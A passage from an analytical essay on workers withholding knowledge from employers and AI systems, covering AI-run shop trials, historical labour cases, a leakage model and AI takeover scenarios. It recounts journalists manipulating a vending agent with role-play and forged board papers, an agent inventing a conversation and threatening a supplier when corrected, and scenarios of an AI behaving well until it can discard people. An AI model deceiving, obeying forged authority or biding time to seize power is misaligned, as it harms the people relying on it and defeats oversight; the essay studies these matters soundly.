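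Each clerk would accept a small payment, and together they lose $90 a day. The AI produces nothing extra in this example, because the clerks still do all the work and do it better than the AI would. The employer gains only because it can threaten to replace them.

The 2025 experiment hints that people understand this competition. When the economists asked what participants would charge for a long survey to train an AI, those who had seen the explanation wanted $13 more than the others. When the economists added that the researchers might use someone else's data if the price was too high, the difference was only $4. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance.

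Suppose instead that the three clerks own their data jointly and bargain together. If talks fail, the employer has no clerks and no AI, so all $300 of daily output depends on a deal. The clerks get half of it, or $50 each, and none of them can undercut the others. If a better AI later raises the output of each job to $120, their half is $60 each. If they had sold their data separately, the employer could have run every job without them, and they would have earned nothing.

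This works only if the group includes everyone whose data could train the assistant. If the employer can buy an assistant trained on clerks at another company, it no longer needs an agreement with Ana, Ben and Carla. The women of Sedaka had the same problem when farmers brought in transplanters from elsewhere. Cullen and her co-authors also acknowledge that highly skilled and less skilled workers may quarrel over how to divide the money, a possibility their model leaves out.

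### Knowledge that employers already hold

Most employers do not ask workers before collecting their data, so a law that let workers refuse would change a good deal. Cullen and her co-authors cite a 2024 OECD survey in which 75 percent of American firms said they collected data by monitoring their workers. Of those firms, 90 percent gave workers no way to opt out. American law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data they produce at work.

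The best evidence of what an employer can do with such records comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support workers as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful workers and suggested replies to everyone else. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and new and less skilled workers gained most.

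The successful workers had little chance to withhold what they knew, because their jobs required them to solve customers' problems and transcripts recorded each solution. Some of the knowledge the assistant passed on was tacit, such as patterns of conversation. A support worker cannot keep her way of calming an angry customer out of a recorded call. The company still employed people to use the assistant, so the study does not show that the recordings could replace them.

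In 2025 Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig considered how AI affects Hayek's case for leaving decisions to the people on the spot when it separates knowledge from its holder. A branch manager's familiarity with local customers is a reason to leave her in charge, but a weaker one if head office can have the same knowledge without her. In the clerks' example, the knowledge that can be separated from them accounts for the $60 of work that the AI can do after they leave.

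A worker may not find out that her employer has used her records. Luo and her co-authors interviewed a former video editor, whom they call Li Yao, nearly a year after she resigned. Old colleagues had told her that the company's advertisements still used an AI clone of her voice. She now spends her evenings scrolling through short videos to collect evidence. Yu Zehui, a Chinese lawyer, told them that it is very hard to catch a company distilling someone, or to prove that it led to a layoff.

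Much knowledge is still missing from these records. In the 2025 experiment, more than 80 percent of participants said they knew things about dealing with clients that their company had not recorded, and about 60 percent had useful work information in private messages or private conversations with AI tools. People may overestimate how much they know that their employer does not. But the information in their private accounts gives them something to withhold, at least until the employer makes everyone use its own systems.

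### Why workers cannot take it back

An employee who changes her mind about teaching an AI system may do so too late. In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trace what can happen to a single correction by a support worker. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer in financial difficulty, and the worker replaces it with one offering an exception that the company allows for hardship.

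1. The system stores the draft and her correction in a log. At this stage someone could find her contribution and delete it, although copies may exist elsewhere.
2. A quality team turns the correction into a model answer, and the assistant looks it up when similar cases arise. Her judgement may now be mixed up with customer details and other people's work.
3. Engineers use the bad reply and the good one to train the AI model. Her contribution is now a slight change in a very large set of numbers, and nobody can point to the part that came from her.
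4. The company uses the trained model to build the next one, which may never have contact with the original correction at all.

Deleting an employee's log after ninety days does not change a model that engineers trained on it in the second week. The company could retrain the model without her data, but that is expensive and only possible if it kept a clean copy of the other training data. Methods exist for making a model forget particular data, but they can damage its other abilities, and it is hard to check whether they have worked. If the training went into a small add-on to the main model, the company can delete the add-on, but it would also lose what everyone else contributed to it.

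A skill file is much easier to withdraw, because it is only text. The company can delete the engineer's note about the test system, as long as nobody has trained a model on it. Ekelhart and colleagues therefore want employers to label each contribution when it enters the system, with who made it and where it went. They also want a fixed procedure for dividing up the material when someone leaves. They present these as design proposals, and current products offer only parts of them.

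According to the same article, workers may hurt themselves by withholding knowledge from an AI assistant. When a support worker corrects the assistant, she teaches it, but she also gets a better reply for the customer she is helping. If she stops correcting it, she either sends bad replies or gives up the tool and works more slowly than her colleagues.

Employees can still withhold what they learn next. Wang Fang will change jobs, someone will fix the memory leak, and the company will revise its hardship rules. An AI that relies on last year's records will give out-of-date advice until somebody corrects it or it finds out for itself. That will happen sooner if the AI already does more of the work, since an agent that runs the load tests will see the results before anyone tells it.

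## Shops run by an AI that relies on people

An AI trained on employees' files usually still works under a human manager. Since 2025, Anthropic (the American maker of the Claude models) and the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs have tried putting AI agents in charge of small businesses instead. The agents chose what to sell and set the prices, and later ones also hired staff. But they needed people to fill the shelves, and they had little information about what happened in the shop beyond what people told them. Customers repeatedly lied to the agents, mostly for fun, and the agents rarely detected the lies.

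### The fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small fridge and some baskets of snacks in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products, change prices and chat with customers on Slack. Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for restocking the fridge but answered Claudius's questions, including ones about local facts, for free.

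Andon Labs withheld one fact from Claudius, that it was also acting as the wholesaler. The customers, nearly all Anthropic employees, mostly bargained, and they talked Claudius into giving out discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. The cubes had become a craze after one employee asked for one as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost. The shop lost money, most steeply from buying metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

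Claudius also made poor use of true information. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Another employee asked why it gave staff 25 percent off when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius accepted the point and announced a plan to end the discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius also invented facts. On 31 March it made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee of Andon Labs, which stocked its fridge, pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius rejected the correction and threatened to find another restocking service. An agent that confuses its own inventions with its records will have trouble detecting other people's lies.

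### Newer models and compulsory price checks

Anthropic then moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave it better tools for comparing suppliers in a web browser, seeing what it had paid for each item, and collecting payment before ordering. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business had few loss-making weeks by the later part of this second phase.

The model and the tools changed over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The customers had also grown tired of asking for discounts.

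A second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash and appointed as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but refunds tripled. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

The new checks worked for facts Claudius could look up, such as a supplier's price. They did not help when employees told it things about the office, or when it missed the need to look something up.

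| What an employee claimed or proposed | What Claudius did | How it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| A whole part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg" | Accepted this without evidence, and later announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual chief executive | Ask the supposed voters |
| Several people were taking items without paying | Tried to hire the employee who reported it as a guard, at $10 an hour | Ask someone else to count the stock |
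| A contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now | Prepared to sign it, with Seymour's approval | Look up the law, since a 1958 act bans such contracts |

Claudius did not discover any of these problems by itself. Other employees told it about the onion law and the minimum wage, and the project's supervisors had to put Seymour back in charge. The report of theft may have been true, but Claudius had no way to check.

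### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal newsroom for three weeks. The journalist Joanna Stern, whose account the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, looked after the machine. It was a cabinet and a fridge with no sensors or locks. Stern stocked it and logged the items, so Claudius depended on her entries to track what it had to sell.

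The first version ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people could message it, but then Stern let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another, Rob Barry, invented a company rule about revealing someone's identity and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though Stern later returned the PlayStation.

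After a week, a second version took over, using Sonnet 4.5 and with Seymour Cash as its boss. It started charging again and turned down requests for lower prices. Long then tried a more elaborate deception:

1. She produced a document that appeared to show that the business was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware. Its supposed mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees.
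2. She wrote notes of a board meeting that had never taken place and named people in the Slack channel as board members.
3. According to these notes, the board had suspended both Seymour's power to approve decisions and all sales for profit.
4. Claudius accepted the papers and passed the news on to Seymour.
5. Seymour talked it over with Claudius and gave in. Everything was free again.

A message to Andon Labs, which had set up the business, could have exposed the forgery. Consulting each other was much less useful to the agents, because both were relying on Long's papers.

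The second version was apparently harder to fool, since Long needed forged documents and Barry had needed only a message. But Long had also had a week's practice, and the result was the same. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its instructions because its conversations had become too long for the model to handle. If so, dozens of people could cause the same failure in such an agent just by sending it many messages, even if none of them told a convincing lie.

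### A shop manager with human staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, which could give people orders. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the company rented the premises for $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, hired the staff and watched the shop through security cameras.

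Even with cameras, Luna still needed people on the spot. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle by talking to Luna, it asked which one, but the candle had no label. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back room because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. "It's almost like I'm running the store," he said, in an interview quoted by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Like the phone workers at Precision, he probably helped his employer by not following his instructions.

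Another employee tested how much they could get away with. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) adds that the employee bought snacks on the company card after Luna had withdrawn permission. Luna also replied "STOP" when the employee announced a trip to a store while nobody else was there to mind the shop.

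Luna knew about the lateness but did little about it. The staff handbook it had written called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and dismissal after further ones. Over several months Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that it formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. It had lost track of the handbook, and in August Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal only after that, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

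Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna then chose a replacement too hastily, recommending someone who had already missed an interview.

The shop has not made a profit. By September Luna had about $60,000 left, and the shop's sales fell far short of the cost of running the AI. Rent alone comes to $37,500 over five months, so the loss may have little to do with what the staff did or didn't say. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December, shows $26,247.21 on Luna's screen, which may be what remained by then.

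### Eggs for a café with no stove

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that spring, managed by an AI agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. To hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offer, according to Fortune (2026).

Mona's most expensive mistakes may have come from not knowing things that nobody was hiding. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To stop fresh tomatoes from spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

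Collins called this mismatched salience. The baristas had no reason to mention the missing stove until the eggs arrived, and Mona did not ask. Staff who wanted the café to fail could have let Mona go on ordering eggs without lying. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

Luna and Mona had newer models than Claudius did, but running a shop or café with employees is a different task from running a fridge, so their results do not show how much the models had improved. Still, Luna refused to give the NBC reporter a discount. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Petersson also said that Luna understood how much money it had, whereas earlier agents had kept buying when close to bankruptcy. Reports disagree about which model Luna was using when it recommended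 the dismissal, as Stan names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8.

### Jokes, bargains and guaranteed wages

Most of the people who fooled these agents were playing. Anthropic's employees wanted cheap tungsten, and the company's testers had asked the Journal's reporters to find weaknesses. None of them risked anything by lying, because Claudius could not dismiss or fine them. Luna's staff had a little more to lose, but Andon Labs was their legal employer and guaranteed their pay. People might lie less often to an AI that could have them jailed, and they would have to lie more carefully.

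The agents also had few ways to check what they were told. A scale under each shelf would have shown Claudius how many cans were left, and questioning three journalists separately might have revealed that the board did not exist. An AI with more money and authority could do both. So the trials probably exaggerate how easily people could deceive an AI that had seized power, although it would have far more facts to check in running a country than in running a shop.

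The reporters' tricks also involved little practical knowledge. Barry and Long lied about company rules and who was in charge, which took no knowledge of how to run the shop. An AI could guard against such lies by confirming orders with a known supervisor, but this would not teach it what workers learn on the job, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. To measure the effect of withheld knowledge, Andon Labs could open several similar shops, ask the staff in half of them to answer only the exact question asked, and compare the losses. It could also record how long each agent took to notice that staff were withholding knowledge.

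The models have also changed since then. The Journal's reporters fooled Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Luna's screen in the December photograph shows the name Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models now available. A stronger model may be much better at spotting a forged document, but it will still need someone to tell it which unlabelled candle a customer is holding, unless it has a camera close enough to see.

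## What made withholding succeed or fail

Most of the people who misled the AI shopkeepers were playing, whereas people in the earlier cases withheld knowledge or skill, usually to protect their pay or their country.

| Who withheld | What the other side could use instead | How it responded | How long the delay lasted | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice transplanters, Sedaka, 1977 | Women from other villages | Some farmers hired them | Just over two weeks | The women, who lost some of the work |
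| Threshers, Sedaka, 1979 | Men who could not come for three days | Farmers raised the pay | A few days at most | Farmers |
| Machinists, Midvale, from 1878 | Taylor's own training, then his cutting experiments | Fines, dismissals and lower piece rates | About three years | The company at first, then the machinists |
| Tobacco mechanics, France, 1950s | Very little | Managers left them alone | Still going on when Crozier studied them | The women who ran the machines |
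| Caterpillar workers, 1991–98 | The engineers' procedures, and new recruits during strikes | The company held out for its own terms | Several years of poorer machines | The workers, the company and its customers |
| Air traffic controllers, 1981 | Supervisors, military controllers and fewer flights | The government dismissed about 11,400 | Days for most flights, years for full staffing | Controllers, airlines and taxpayers |
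| Football cutters, Sialkot, 2012–13 | A test in front of the owner | Most owners did nothing until outsiders offered a bonus | More than a year | Owners, in wasted leather |
| Phone workers, southern China | Output figures, once workers could use their methods freely | Managers enforced the posted instructions | Unknown | The factory, in lost output |
| Officials, miners and railwaymen, Ruhr, 1923 | Foreign railwaymen, and coal already above ground | Expulsions, hostages and a blockade | More than eight months | People in the Ruhr, and anyone with savings in marks |
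| French workers under German rule, 1940–44 | French firms willing to sell | Germany bought their output with French money | Nobody can measure it | The French public |
| Office staff facing AI copies, 2026 | Stored emails, chats and recordings | Employers collect the records | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The threshers won with a common skill because the wet rice had to be threshed quickly. The air traffic controllers lost even though they had the rarest skill in the table, so rare skill did not decide these contests.

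People held out longest when withholding did not cost them their income. The mechanics, the cutters and the phone workers received their normal pay throughout. The Ruhr's workers held out as long as the wages from Berlin still had value.

The table probably understates how often quiet withholding works, because successful concealment rarely leaves a record. We know about the phone workers' tricks only because three students joined their production lines.

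### A simple model of leaks

Suppose ten people in a town know which valve sticks at the waterworks, and each would tell an occupier with probability 0.2. The occupier needs only one of them to talk. Each person stays silent with probability 0.8, so all ten stay silent with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. The fact leaks the other 89 percent of the time. In general, if n people hold an item and each would tell with probability p, then

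chance that the item leaks = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

An occupier that needs m different items, each with n holders, has to succeed with every one of them:

chance of getting all m items = [1 − (1 − p)^n]^m.

Now suppose that running the waterworks takes fifty such facts, and that three people know each one.

| Chance that each person tells | Chance of getting any one fact | Chance of getting all fifty |
|---|---|---|
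| 0.5 | 87.5 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 0.7 | 97.3 percent | 25 percent |
| 0.8 | 99.2 percent | 67 percent |
| 0.9 | 99.9 percent | 95 percent |

A town that keeps half its people silent (p = 0.5) looks almost perfectly safe by this measure, even though the occupier still learns about 44 of the fifty facts on average. If the plant will run, however badly, on any forty of them, the occupier succeeds about 96 percent of the time. Holding many separate facts protects people only if the work stops when a few are missing.

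The formulas also hold only if people decide independently, which colleagues and neighbours rarely do. Deciding together helps people keep a single shared secret. If the ten who know about the valve make one joint decision, with a 20 percent chance of telling, the secret leaks 20 percent of the time instead of 89 percent.

Shared morale can hurt people who are guarding many secrets. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole town loses heart, raising p, the chance that any one person talks, to 0.9, and an even chance that it stands firm and p stays at 0.1. The average is still 0.5, but the occupier now gets all fifty facts about 48 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent. In the Ruhr, unions and works councils kept people united for months before resistance collapsed in many places at once.

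A secret is also more likely to leak the longer it has to be kept. If only one person knows a fact and has a 5 percent chance of telling it in any given month, the chance of a leak is 46 percent within a year and 84 percent within three years. The secret is safe only if the fact goes out of date first, for instance because someone replaces the valve.

### Pay, threats and substitutes

Pay raises p, and the buyer has to persuade only one holder of each fact. When several people hold the same fact, they may undercut one another, like the three insurance clerks, but a sole holder can ask for much more.

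Threats are less predictable. In *The Economics of Coercion and Conflict* (2013), the economic historian Mark Harrison points out that a person under coercion still makes a choice, although every option leaves her worse off than before. A robber who demands "your money or your life" leaves that choice to the victim.

Harrison uses Poland in 1939 to explain why people sometimes choose the more painful option. Poland fought a German invasion it had little chance of defeating. Poles believed the country was theirs by right, their leaders put honour above avoiding a war, and giving in would have destroyed part of their identity as Poles. An occupier's threats can strengthen motives like these, so p may rise for some people and fall for others.

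Threats also encourage false answers, which the model leaves out. A frightened person may say whatever will end the questioning. The occupier can check answers by separately questioning several people who know the secret and comparing what they say, so a widely shared secret is easier both to extract and to check.

A substitute gives the occupier another way to get each fact. If its own engineers would find out a given fact with probability q, the occupier misses it only when they fail and every holder stays silent:

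chance of getting one fact = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)^n.

With three holders and p = 0.5, raising q from 0 to 0.9 increases the chance of getting all fifty facts from 0.1 percent to 53 percent, even though the townspeople are no more willing to talk. Redesigning the work reduces m instead. If the occupier simplifies the plant until only ten facts matter, it has a 26 percent chance of getting all ten without any help from its own engineers. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it cut the number of flights.

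The model works for facts that a person could state if she wanted to, but an occupier can use her tacit knowledge only by getting her to do the work well.

### Why force gets effort more easily than care

In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) distinguished work that mainly needs effort from work that mainly needs care. An overseer can see whether a man is carrying ore, and fear of a beating will probably make him carry it faster. It is much harder to see whether he is paying attention, and fear may make him less attentive. Fenoaltea cited psychological research in which strong arousal helped people with physical tasks but not with mental ones. He therefore expected employers to use pain for heavy labour and rewards for careful work.

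Mining in Spanish America fits this pattern. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced labourers carried and ground the ore, but the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the gold mines of the Chocó, in Colombia, slaves did the mining even though separating gold from river deposits took care. But an unusually large number of them gained their freedom, and an owner can offer the prospect of freedom as a reward to a slave whose attention he needs.

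*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) gives another reason why forced labour is poorly suited to careful work. In its mathematical model, an employer first spends money on "guns", meaning anything that makes it worse for a worker to refuse the job, including guards and confiscated identity papers. He then pays her when the work succeeds and can punish her when it fails.

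Suppose his threats let him pay her $1 less for each success. If she succeeds half the time, this saves him 50 cents on average. If she works harder and succeeds nine times out of ten, it saves him 90 cents. Force is therefore worth more to an employer who wants more effort. He keeps adding force until

cost of one more unit of force = a,

where a is the chance that she succeeds. In the model, force always raises effort, but it harms the worker by more than the employer gains. Workers with somewhere better to go face less of it.

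In the model, a coerced worker also has a reason not to become good at her job. Suppose learning one plant's oddities would make an operator worth $20 a day more to her employer but only $5 a day more to anyone else. The employer would respond by demanding more effort and using more force, so she would learn less than a free worker would. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest this is why coercion is rare in careful work, which often depends on skills specific to one employer.

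The two explanations have different consequences for an occupier. If fear spoils people's judgement, an operator who already knows her plant well will still run it badly under threat. If coerced people avoid learning, the occupier can use what she already knows until the plant changes. Both explanations may be true. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that the employer can see whether the work succeeded. If a fault takes years to appear, as many did in Caterpillar's bulldozers, the employer cannot punish anyone in time.

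During the First World War, German mine owners in the Ruhr used forced labour by prisoners of war to replace miners. Using data on all the Ruhr's mines, Jopp estimated in *War, Coal, and Forced Labor* (2021) that a typical prisoner was 32 percent as productive as a regular miner. At the average mine that used prisoners, they accounted for 36 percent of the yearly fall in productivity during the war. Jopp also found that violence was not a powerful incentive.

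This is good evidence that forced miners are a poor substitute for willing ones, but it does not measure how much the prisoners held back, because some may have been hungry, ill or new to mining. Prisoners still produced 3.9 percent of the coal mined during the war.

Forced labourers can also build complicated machines if someone else has designed the work. Germany used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers to build V-2 rockets in the Second World War (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*). A third of them died. A fairly small group of engineers did the development work, and production reached more than 600 rockets a month. As at Potosí, the regime relied on force mainly where it needed many workers, and accepted a terrible number of deaths.

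### Heisenberg and the German atomic bomb

When an expert fails to provide information, the people in power have to work out whether she is hiding it or does not know it. Historians have argued for decades about which was true of Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project. The project began in September 1939 and never came close to producing a bomb.

In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk published a bestseller, translated as *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, which claimed that German physicists deliberately kept the bomb from Hitler. Jungk later called the book an example of wishful thinking, and even some of Heisenberg's defenders do not accept its story. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, argues that Heisenberg had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was possible but would take too long to build during the war, and that he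 was relieved not to have to choose between building one and refusing. In this account, he neither sabotaged the project nor bungled it. Gottstein worked at Heisenberg's institute for twenty years and heard part of this account from him.

The historian Mark Walker has stronger evidence against deliberate withholding. In a talk to political leaders in early 1942, Heisenberg described uranium-235 and plutonium as explosives of "utterly unimaginable effect". He argued that Germany should continue the research because the Americans were probably doing it too, though he did not promise a bomb in time to win the war. He is unlikely to have given that talk if he was trying to hide the idea of an atomic bomb from the Nazi leadership.

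Popp and his co-authors think he had little to hide. In their view, the German scientists never understood how a bomb would work, and the government never asked them for an explanation it could base a decision on. They reject Walker's suggestion that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had.

Even in secretly recorded conversations, German scientists disagreed about whether they had wanted to build an atomic bomb. From July 1945 the British held Heisenberg and nine other German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. After hearing that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, the scientists argued about why they had not built one. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Erich Bagge later called it absurd for Weizsäcker to say that he had not wanted success, and added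 that not all of them had felt that way.

The transcripts contain support for almost every theory, according to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022). The British transcribed only the parts they thought important and reused the recording discs, and most of the German text is lost. The scientists were also beginning to agree on a version of events that they could accept. Bagge's diary shows how such a version could develop. In 1945 he complained that some of Germany's best physicists had done nothing to help isolate uranium-235, but the edited version he published in the 1950s gave the impression that they had never seriously thought about building a bomb.

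At Farm Hall, Heisenberg's first explanation of the Hiroshima bomb was badly wrong, but he soon worked out the correct critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at the American bomb laboratory, as concluding that Heisenberg "did not know critical information" but could have derived it if he had tried.

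If Bethe was right, Heisenberg could not have revealed the number under questioning, because he had never calculated it. An expert who suspects where a calculation will lead can keep the answer from everyone by not doing the calculation. In the leakage model, the number of holders is then zero. But an outsider cannot distinguish this from a lack of interest in the problem, and Heisenberg may have seen no need for an exact figure for a bomb he thought impracticable.

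Whatever his motives, he probably had little leverage by 1942. Popp and colleagues calculate that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs only if it had begun an all-out effort by about mid-1940. It spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war and about 2 billion on the V-2. A correct value for the critical mass might have led Germany to spend more on nuclear research, but it would not have provided the factories needed to build a bomb.

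### Gene Sharp and the power to refuse

Heisenberg's government could do without his cooperation on a bomb because it had other weapons to build. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp argued that every ruler needs the cooperation of the population as a whole, because rulers have no power of their own. He listed six sources of their power: authority, people who obey them, those people's skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish.

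Sharp argued that all six sources of a ruler's power depend on cooperation. A government needs engineers to keep the electricity on and clerks to collect taxes. Even punishment requires police officers to make arrests and guards to run the prisons. If enough people refuse for long enough, the ruler can no longer govern. Sharp warned that rulers would respond with violence, and he wanted resisters to plan and train as carefully as an army.

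The Australian social scientist Brian Martin objected in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (1989) that this picture of a ruler facing his subjects is too simple. People depend on one another through bureaucracies, markets and families, and they cannot withdraw from these just by deciding to stop obeying. Liberman's argument about people who live on wages and bought food supports this objection.

Sharp's argument also concerns what people can do if enough of them act together, which doesn't much help someone deciding whether to refuse today, who may go to prison while her colleague answers the question. Under the leakage model, this problem is worse for skills and knowledge than for some of Sharp's other sources of power. A tax strike by 80 percent of a town costs the ruler most of the revenue, but if 80 percent of the people who know a fact keep it secret, the ruler can still learn it from the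 rest.

The cases support a narrower version of Sharp's claim. Everyone in the table who wanted work done needed somebody's skill, but not always that of the people refusing. Only the French tobacco company had almost nobody else to turn to.

The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung raised a harder problem for Sharp, which is that rulers may not need the people they oppress. A government that wants a population's land rather than its labour may be glad to see everyone stop work and leave. Galtung thought people in this position had to influence the government through others whose cooperation it did need, such as its own citizens or allies. The people of the Ruhr had a connection of this kind because Poincaré needed British and American help.

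## Could people slow an AI that needs what they know?

Every human ruler needs somebody's cooperation. An AI that took over a country would need people too, but perhaps only for a few years, until it had enough robots and had learned enough to run things without them. The argument that people could slow it down in the meantime has five premises:

1. The AI needs knowledge that only people hold.
2. Those people realise whom they are serving.
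3. Enough of them refuse to share what they know, even at a cost to themselves.
4. The AI cannot tell refusal from ignorance, or check the answers it gets.
5. The delay comes before the AI can replace them, and lasts long enough for others to act.

All five premises have to be true. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be 0.7^5, or about 17 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a premise can be partly true. A few refusals, for example, might still cause a short delay. But showing that an AI would need people does not settle much, because the other four premises are harder to defend.

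### An AI could wait until it no longer needs people

Many writers on AI risk accept that an AI would depend on people at first. They doubt that this would protect anyone for long, because the AI could behave well until it no longer needed people.

In one of the two endings of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". So it gives politicians excellent advice, trades favours and mostly obeys the rules. During 2028 it manages the building of new factories. People who have lost their jobs flock there for very high salaries, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030, when robots do nearly all the work, Agent-5's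 successor kills almost everyone.

This story depends on workers following instructions, but it does not require the AI to be extraordinarily persuasive. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that an AI with goals of its own could move against people as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

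In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would kill everyone. They stress in the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, that their takeover story is not a prediction. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that an AI would begin by getting people to do things for it, because that would be the easiest way to act in the physical world. But people are very slow by its standards, so it would have them build faster machinery and then stop using them. It would not have to tell them what the work was for. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares explained that he wants the United States, China and other countries to prevent this by acting together before anyone builds such an AI.

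The same reasoning applies to a person who uses AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer need these people, and could use AI workers to break strikes and civil disobedience after a coup. He could even replace the allies who had helped him.

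In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without anyone seizing power. They argue that states and markets serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil revenue and face less pressure to listen to their citizens. Unions would lose leverage in the same way, because employers could replace workers with AI.

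If these writers are right, a capable AI would avoid the situation the five premises describe, in which it rules openly while still needing people. It might still end up there if it misjudged how much it needed them or had to act early because people were about to shut it down. Practical knowledge may therefore be more useful before a takeover than after one, because every job the AI cannot yet do gives it a reason to wait. But the delay helps people only if they use it to find out what the AI is doing, whereas in *AI 2027* they use it to build the AI's robots.

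### Knowledge that only people have

An AI might lack a great deal of practical knowledge. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people in all.

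Cotra replied to Lee's example that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip factories are so profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out what was missing by reading the textbooks and experimenting. The sapphire measurements support Lee, since the Glasgow physicists needed more than one visit from a willing expert. But Taylor learned to cut steel faster than the machinists without asking them how they did it, which supports Cotra. This took him twenty-six years, and nobody knows how much of that time an AI could save. It could plan the trials and analyse the results much faster, but the properties of the steel would still limit how fast a lathe could cut it.

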